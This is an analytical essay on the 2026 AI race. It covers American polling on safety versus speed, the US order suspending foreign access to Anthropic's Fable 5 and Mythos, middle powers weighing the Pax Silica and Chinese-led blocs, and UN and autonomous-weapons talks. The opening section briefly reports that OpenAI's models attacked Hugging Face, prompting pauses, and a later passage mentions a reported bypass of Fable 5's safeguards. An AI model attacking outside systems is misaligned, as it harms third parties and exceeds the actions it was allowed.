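The most detailed comment on the other side said that the industry could cool the race with "a little bit of coordination". Developers want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 US nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against all of them. They could form a mutual insurance company, owned by the developers it insures, which would set minimum standards, police its members and support joint safety research. Governments could help by making it easier for competitors to share incident reports.

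American nuclear operators set a precedent when they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. But they acted only after the accident, just as OpenAI's halts in July and August 2026 followed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Fear of a public disaster may therefore do more to prevent a second disaster than a first.

A mutual insurer would have good reason to inspect its members, since all would pay for one member's carelessness. But the insurer could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so premiums would reflect only the smaller risks. Shared standards could also lead to antitrust lawsuits like the one that followed the calls to slow down. The expert was less confident about rivalry between states, which no insurer could police.

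### Speed or safety

Large majorities of Americans choose safety over speed in AI development when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result.

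The answers were similar in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and warnings from people inside the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. When given four options for what companies should do, 30 percent chose to have them stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to have them slow down. The month's news may have raised these figures, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, almost the same as in March.

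A poll that did not mention safety found a smaller majority. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Most of the others thought the pace was about right.

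The alternatives on offer can change the answer even more. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, whom the institute surveyed on June 10–11 through online panels that people choose to join. It made them choose between pairs of policies:

| First policy | Second policy | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
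| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |

A supporter of a ban could use this survey to report that 63 percent of voters want one, and an opponent could report that only 21 percent do. The preference for mandatory standards holds in both comparisons.

Respondents in all these polls could accept slower AI without giving anything up. A question that tied delay to a specific loss, such as a medical treatment arriving two years later, would be a harder test of their support. People also don't always act on their concerns. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China, yet DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after January 2025.

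### Questions that name China

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules usually argue that caution would mean losing to China, so a fair survey question has to mention that risk. On April 3–7, 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter regulation, even if that might give China the lead in AI, and protecting the American lead. A majority chose stricter regulation, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

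A year earlier, the same firm asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority favoured those too. Naming China therefore does not seem to eliminate the majority for caution, but it may shrink that majority, and comparing polls from different years cannot show by how much. A better test would ask two random halves of one sample the same question and mention China to only one half. The result also comes from a single firm, and other wording, such as a warning about Chinese military power, might produce a different answer.

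Competing with China also ranks lower in polls that ask about each goal separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a March survey for a coalition of artists and musicians, though the coalition campaigns for limits on AI. Because people can rate both goals highly, these polls reveal less about priorities than a forced choice does.

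Many Americans also wrongly believe that China leads in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones. People who believe that China already leads may favor strict rules because they see no American lead to lose. If politicians convinced voters that the United States was ahead, support for the rules could fall, or it could rise because people felt safer.

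### The 64 percent who would hold back superintelligence

Sixty-four percent of Americans think that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it is shown to be safe, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said it should never be developed and 34 percent wanted development only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.

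The Future of Life Institute published the survey alongside a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Before giving their views, respondents read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated lists of both. This material was fairly balanced, but people who had just considered human extinction may have answered more cautiously.

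Fifty-nine percent of the same respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Many of them must also have wanted to hold it back, since this majority and the majority that favored holding it back add up to well over 100 percent.

Other surveys have found majorities of different sizes. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to inflate agreement. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

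### Room for politicians

Public opinion gives American politicians considerable room to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes concern about AI as bipartisan and thinks either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach. Neither party had done so by September 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

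Public opinion may already have limited what Congress can do. Only 16 percent of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. This helps explain why federal preemption has struggled, although senators had other reasons to defend their states' powers. But majority support does not guarantee a law. Trump rejected a slowdown in the same month that 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop.

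Roussel and colleagues cite polls as a sign that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which in their model makes a pause more likely. However, voters' worries may not carry over to governments. The polls also covered only Americans, so they do not show whether people in China or Europe would make the same choice, or whether the Chinese government would respond if its public did.

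Voters can want both safeguards and continued competition. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of both Republicans and Democrats supported mandatory safety tests before release. Controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries had the support of 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. Dario Amodei proposed much the same combination in September.

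## Smaller states between the two AI powers

Americans who worry about AI can vote for the government that regulates Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. People in Britain, Kazakhstan and Indonesia depend on the same companies without having that vote. Their governments can have a say over AI in three ways:

- access to the best models and chips, and some assurance of keeping it;
- influence over how developers build and test their systems;
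- a voice in international rules.

A state can help test an AI model without having secure access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June 2026. Less than two weeks after the launch, Britain lost the use of the model and could not get it back by asking.

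### The June 2026 cut-off

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications.

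The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea (TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body with access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic replied that the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

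The order did not name Mythos Preview, the version the Glasswing partners had been using, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. But The Next Web (2026) reported that partners in Europe, including ENISA and NATO, lost access without notice or a date for its return. The same article reported that ENISA's access was still under discussion days earlier, so some of these institutions may have been promised access but not yet received it.

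On June 26, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Defenders in allied countries still could not use the model for the next few days. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Mythos 5 stayed limited to Glasswing partners, Android Authority reported. According to Coleman, Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations, so partners abroad may have waited longer.

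### What allies could do about it

Smaller states could complain about the US order. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*), and Brussels objected to discrimination against Europeans (Bertuzzi, 2026). Public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a wake-up call, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and, The Next Web reported, was told there was "zero chance".

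None of these governments had a legal way to get the models back. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but no European law can make an American company supply one when the US government forbids it. Access returned after talks between Anthropic and the US government and a promise of stronger filters. Allied diplomats may have helped in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

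In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, an essay on Canada's prime minister and other middle-power leaders, Newman (2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The June episode partly supports this. Anthropic decided which foreign institutions could join Project Glasswing, so a government that wanted Mythos had to persuade the company first. But when the US government gave Anthropic an order it openly disagreed with, the company obeyed the same day, so a foreign government needed Washington's consent as well.

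The cut-off hurt some users more than others. Offices could switch to an older Claude model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model. A water company looking for security flaws in its control software lost more, because Anthropic had offered it Mythos specifically for work that ordinary models did less well.

The episode is strong evidence that allies depend on Washington, but weaker evidence that competition with China was the reason for the order. The order treated British and Chinese citizens alike, and Americans lost access to the models too. If the US government had wanted only to keep the models from China, it could have exempted its allies. Fortune suggested that the order had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company".

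The cut-off also made governments want AI of their own (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*), and French leaders called for more support for Mistral. Yet in late June, at about the time the US government was restoring access for American organisations first, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains. France had at first opposed joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers make such decisions because they have built no framework of their own and therefore fall back on Washington's, even when they trust it less.

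### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two blocs offer different things:

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2025, with the United States and six others | July 2026, with 29 founding states |
| Members include | EU, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia |
| Main attraction | A place in the supply chain for minerals, chips and compute | A voice in AI standards, and help with infrastructure |
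| Entry | Partners that Washington trusts | Almost any state willing to sign |

Membership of Pax Silica promises technology partnerships and factory jobs, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026). Brookings says it also offers some protection against Chinese pressure, for example over critical minerals. *The AI Cold War* (2026), published by the data graphics website Voronoi, describes the Chinese-led organisation as open to almost anyone, with financing for infrastructure. However, Chinese funding for AI in poorer countries does not depend on the new organisation. AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, has found Chinese official grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the top recipients.

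Pax Silica's main condition is that members stay out of competing AI initiatives. On August 14, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a broader American statement on AI in June. Under the draft, countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. In October, the department publicly told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI.

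Both versions are ambiguous. Brookings points out that the draft never mentioned China and that its wording could cover a European, Japanese and Korean project that did not involve China. The October version is narrower in one respect, because a country could argue that it had signed the Shanghai agreement without engaging substantively. The department has not said what a country would lose by belonging to both.

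According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, the tone differs because the United States already has a network of allies and can set conditions, while China has to attract partners to build an alternative. Consistent with this, China's embassy in Washington said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". But China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies the same month, although it still lets its companies give models away.

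### Kazakhstan and Indonesia

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization. "Everyone is hedging," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, minerals that AI hardware requires, and cheap electricity for data centres. Communities in the United States increasingly resist such centres.

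Kazakhstan has attracted large investments from both sides while hedging between them. In 2026 its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials, and Xi Jinping met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July 2026 to expand cooperation. The record Chinese figure predates both blocs, so it cannot be a reward for joining either. The $10 billion for the Nvidia deal is a maximum, and how much of it turns into working data centres will depend partly on American export policy.

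Masalimova calls Kazakhstan's position "very precarious". A data centre full of Nvidia chips would be an asset to the country, but the United States could then put pressure on it by holding up licences for new chips or restricting chip maintenance. China is a neighbour and a major trading partner, so leaving its organisation would also have consequences. So far Kazakhstan has not had to choose, and in late October, more than two months after the report on the draft letter, it still belonged to both.

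Indonesia has joined only the Chinese-led organisation, but its government wants the benefits of both. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, who wants the country to choose whichever system is best. Indonesia has copper and is the world's dominant source of nickel.

Nickel gives Indonesia less leverage over AI than its market share suggests. Most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries, and a supply interruption would hurt carmakers long before it prevented anyone from training an AI model. Chinese companies also own much of Indonesia's refining capacity, so the country cannot easily offer the United States an alternative to Chinese supply. Kazakhstan and Indonesia can use their minerals to bargain over AI only if buyers cannot soon find those minerals elsewhere.

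Singapore's government says it is considering joining China's organisation, which would be a harder test of the American warning. Singapore was one of Pax Silica's first signatories, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Washington can overlook Kazakhstan's double membership as an exception, but if it also overlooked Singapore's, few other governments would take the warning seriously.

### Four possible worlds

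A country refused a frontier model loses a great deal if the alternatives are poor and not much if they are nearly as good. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, therefore starts from two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. Together they give four scenarios, each of which favours a different strategy:

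| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What would help a smaller state most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control of something the leading power needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Reliable alliances, and a pooled model as a fallback |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Very quick adoption, and help for people it displaces |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Steady adoption in industries where the country is already strong |

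In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few developers build systems that nobody can easily copy. They learn to prevent distillation and keep their research secret, while export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The US government then has a reason and the means to ration access to the best models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the June order as the beginning of such a regime.

The world can move quickly from one scenario to another, as it did in 2026. In July, Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up, and a government might reasonably have planned for fast progress and a small gap. By December, the best Chinese models were about eight months behind and the gap was growing. It would have been a mistake to base a ten-year plan on either month's rankings.

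How much the gap matters also depends on the task. A cheap model may translate documents or answer customers as well as the best one. But a bank defending itself against an attacker who has the best model can lose a lot of money even if its own model is only slightly worse. A country can therefore be in both Adopt for Advantage for its shops and Chokepoint World for its cyber defence.

### Leverage, pooled models and adoption

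Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht similarly advises countries to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. The best-known example is the Netherlands, with ASML's machines. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies chipmaking materials and equipment.

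Leverage from a supply bottleneck works slowly, so it is more likely to discourage a long or permanent cut-off than a sudden one. If the Dutch government had stopped exports of ASML's machines in June, American companies would have had fewer chips a year or two later, but Dutch users would still have been without Fable 5 that week. The United States could also have retaliated at once. Its rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so it has some control over the same machines. There is no public sign that the Netherlands considered stopping exports.

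Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a friendlier bargain in which democratic middle powers help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI. Here the race would strengthen smaller states, because an ally's help is worth more to a power that fears losing. Forethought recognises that the bargain would be hard to enforce. If the United States broke its promise after winning, an ally such as Britain could do little about it.

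Smaller states would depend less on promises of continued access if they built models together. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of a podcast interview with him. That averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. The group might never catch up, but it might get a model good enough to keep its hospitals and ministries running if it were cut off from foreign ones, which is a more realistic aim.

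The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says that if mid-sized economies rely on foreign frontier models, the states that control those models can withhold the best ones, build in their own values or charge unfavourable prices. It adds that economies that avoid the models fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. Pooling resources is supposed to spare them this choice.

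The third strategy is to rely on foreign models and get as much benefit from them as possible. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This costs much less than training a model, and the country benefits before anyone knows which scenario will come true. But losing access to a foreign model becomes more disruptive with each hospital or tax office that adopts it. ORF Middle East, a think tank, therefore advises governments to plan for leaving a provider as carefully as they choose one. In practice, this means storing data in portable formats and testing a second model before they need it.

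Leicht has thus argued for all three strategies. A country that can afford them can combine them, adopting foreign models now while building leverage and a fallback. Few countries can afford all three alone, and *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), which compares India and the United Arab Emirates, concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries.

### Brookings' case for acting together

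Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough money, talent, industrial data and customers to keep some freedom of action, but waste these resources on separate national projects. Under its proposal, which it calls "modular sovereignty", countries would share whatever needs scale, such as computing centres and large training runs, and each would control its own applications. They would keep buying American chips and using Chinese open-weight models where this was safe and cheap.

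The group would focus on AI that runs machines rather than try to build a better chatbot. Brookings sees a better opening there because American companies are less established. China is already strong in this field, with 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so the group would concentrate on power grids, ports, railways, hospitals and defence, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It would start with Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and factories.

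Government purchasing would provide much of the money. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with the €10 billion of public funds behind the EU's planned gigafactories. Most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so the comparison overstates the money available for AI. But if governments committed even 1 percent to AI systems from the group, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders, which they could borrow against. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

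The effort has serious weaknesses, most of which Brookings acknowledges. It would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible sources could provide tens of billions. Noetra does not expect its main robotics model until around 2030, and its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still delay it. Washington might also treat the group as one of the "duplicative initiatives" in its draft letter and threaten its members' supply of chips.

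In June 2026, such a coalition could have given some essential services a system that no foreign government could switch off, though it would not have given Europe a replacement for Mythos. For a power grid, protection from a shutoff may matter more than having the best model. The plan is therefore stronger as insurance than as a way to gain equal standing with the United States and China.

### How much swing countries can bargain

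In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Kyle Chan is more hopeful about what he calls "swing countries", which both powers want on their side. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of access.

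Swing countries have succeeded in getting investment and ordinary technology from both the United States and China. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's advanced chips, and in September its company Humain presented a platform built on a Chinese open model. Japan is closely aligned with the United States but will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto. Hass (2025) advises Southeast Asian governments to keep this balance and to warn both powers that capricious decisions will discourage long-term investment in their technology.

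No smaller state has shown that it can negotiate access to a frontier model against Washington's wishes. Britain is among the closest American allies and has one of the best government testing bodies in the world, but it still did not get access in June. A swing country might have had more leverage than Britain because it could threaten to turn to China. That threat would have had little force, however, since China had no model equal to Mythos to offer.

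Chips and models also differ in how easily governments can restrict them. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that policy can split hardware supply chains but cannot stop software from crossing borders, so the blocs cannot separate completely. If she is right, Washington could force a country to choose a side over data centres but still be unable to stop its companies from downloading Chinese models.

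Open-weight models strengthen the swing countries' position because nobody can take back a copy once someone has downloaded it. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models more for affordability, access and control than out of allegiance to either power. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price of American ones. The price advantage has since shrunk in at least some tests, but developers can still adapt these models to local languages and laws, which gives a country some influence over how its AI behaves even though it had none over the original training.

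This independence is limited because a country needs chips to run a downloaded model, and many will rent them from American or Chinese companies. It also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish new versions, since a model from 2026 will be of little use in 2029. Open weights also don't solve the problem that Project Glasswing addressed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those models has open weights, a smaller state will be able to use it for defence, but attackers will get it at the same time.

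Competition between the two powers has therefore brought smaller states both offers and conditions. Without a rival, the United States would have less reason to court Kazakhstan, and China would have less reason to spread its models so widely. Nobody would warn smaller states against joining the other side's organisation either. These states lack frontier models mainly because of the expense. But the race itself will have reduced their influence if the State Department starts to enforce its condition, for example by removing a country from Pax Silica or refusing it chips because it works with China.

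### The United Nations and the New Delhi summit

In international rule-making, small states have the advantage of numbers. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, and in August 2025 it created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They write a yearly summary of the research, which should inform governments without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting for governments, companies and others, with the first two sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

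The panel could help governments without their own specialists test claims made by companies or the two powers. But it cannot make developers hand over models or safety reports, so it knows little more about unreleased systems than other outsiders do. The dialogue cannot bind anyone. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote was a clear victory for the smaller states, but it placed no duty on any AI company.

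The same month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Earlier summits were held in Britain, South Korea and France, and this was the first in a developing country. The first summit had concentrated on extreme risks, while India gave more attention to who benefits from AI and who can afford it. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and China. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit in Paris.

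The declaration drew wide support partly because it required little. Its commitments are voluntary, and during the summit the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Influence over an agenda still matters because it affects which problems officials and researchers work on. But India also signed the Pax Silica declaration during the summit week, which probably matters more for chips and investment.

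*Brokerage in the Black Box*, a 2026 conference paper on swing states in AI governance, describes three competing approaches to rules: an American one led by markets, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one based on rights. This competition lets a country like India borrow from each and present itself as a go-between. It also makes it easy for every government to sign the same declaration and interpret it in its own way.

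### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiation concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for them. Experts have two years to draft the text. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments left open whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

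Most states had wanted rules on lethal autonomous weapons for years, and in December 2024 a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons passed by 166 votes to 3. But the Geneva talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block what nearly everyone else wants. The smaller states did get a drafting process with a shorter timetable than the United States had proposed. In exchange, they postponed the most important question, which any state that resists binding rules can raise again when the text is ready.

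If talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons fail to reach consensus, smaller states can negotiate a treaty outside it. Canada and other governments did this in the 1990s, after talks under the convention produced only weak limits on landmines. Their treaty, a complete ban, opened for signature in 1997. More than 160 states joined, and the treaty made the weapon much less acceptable. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states near Russia have recently left.

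A treaty of that kind could have some effect on autonomous weapons, because dozens of countries buy and use military drones and could promise not to let them choose their own targets. It would have much less effect on frontier models. Nearly all of their developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two countries would bind almost none of them.
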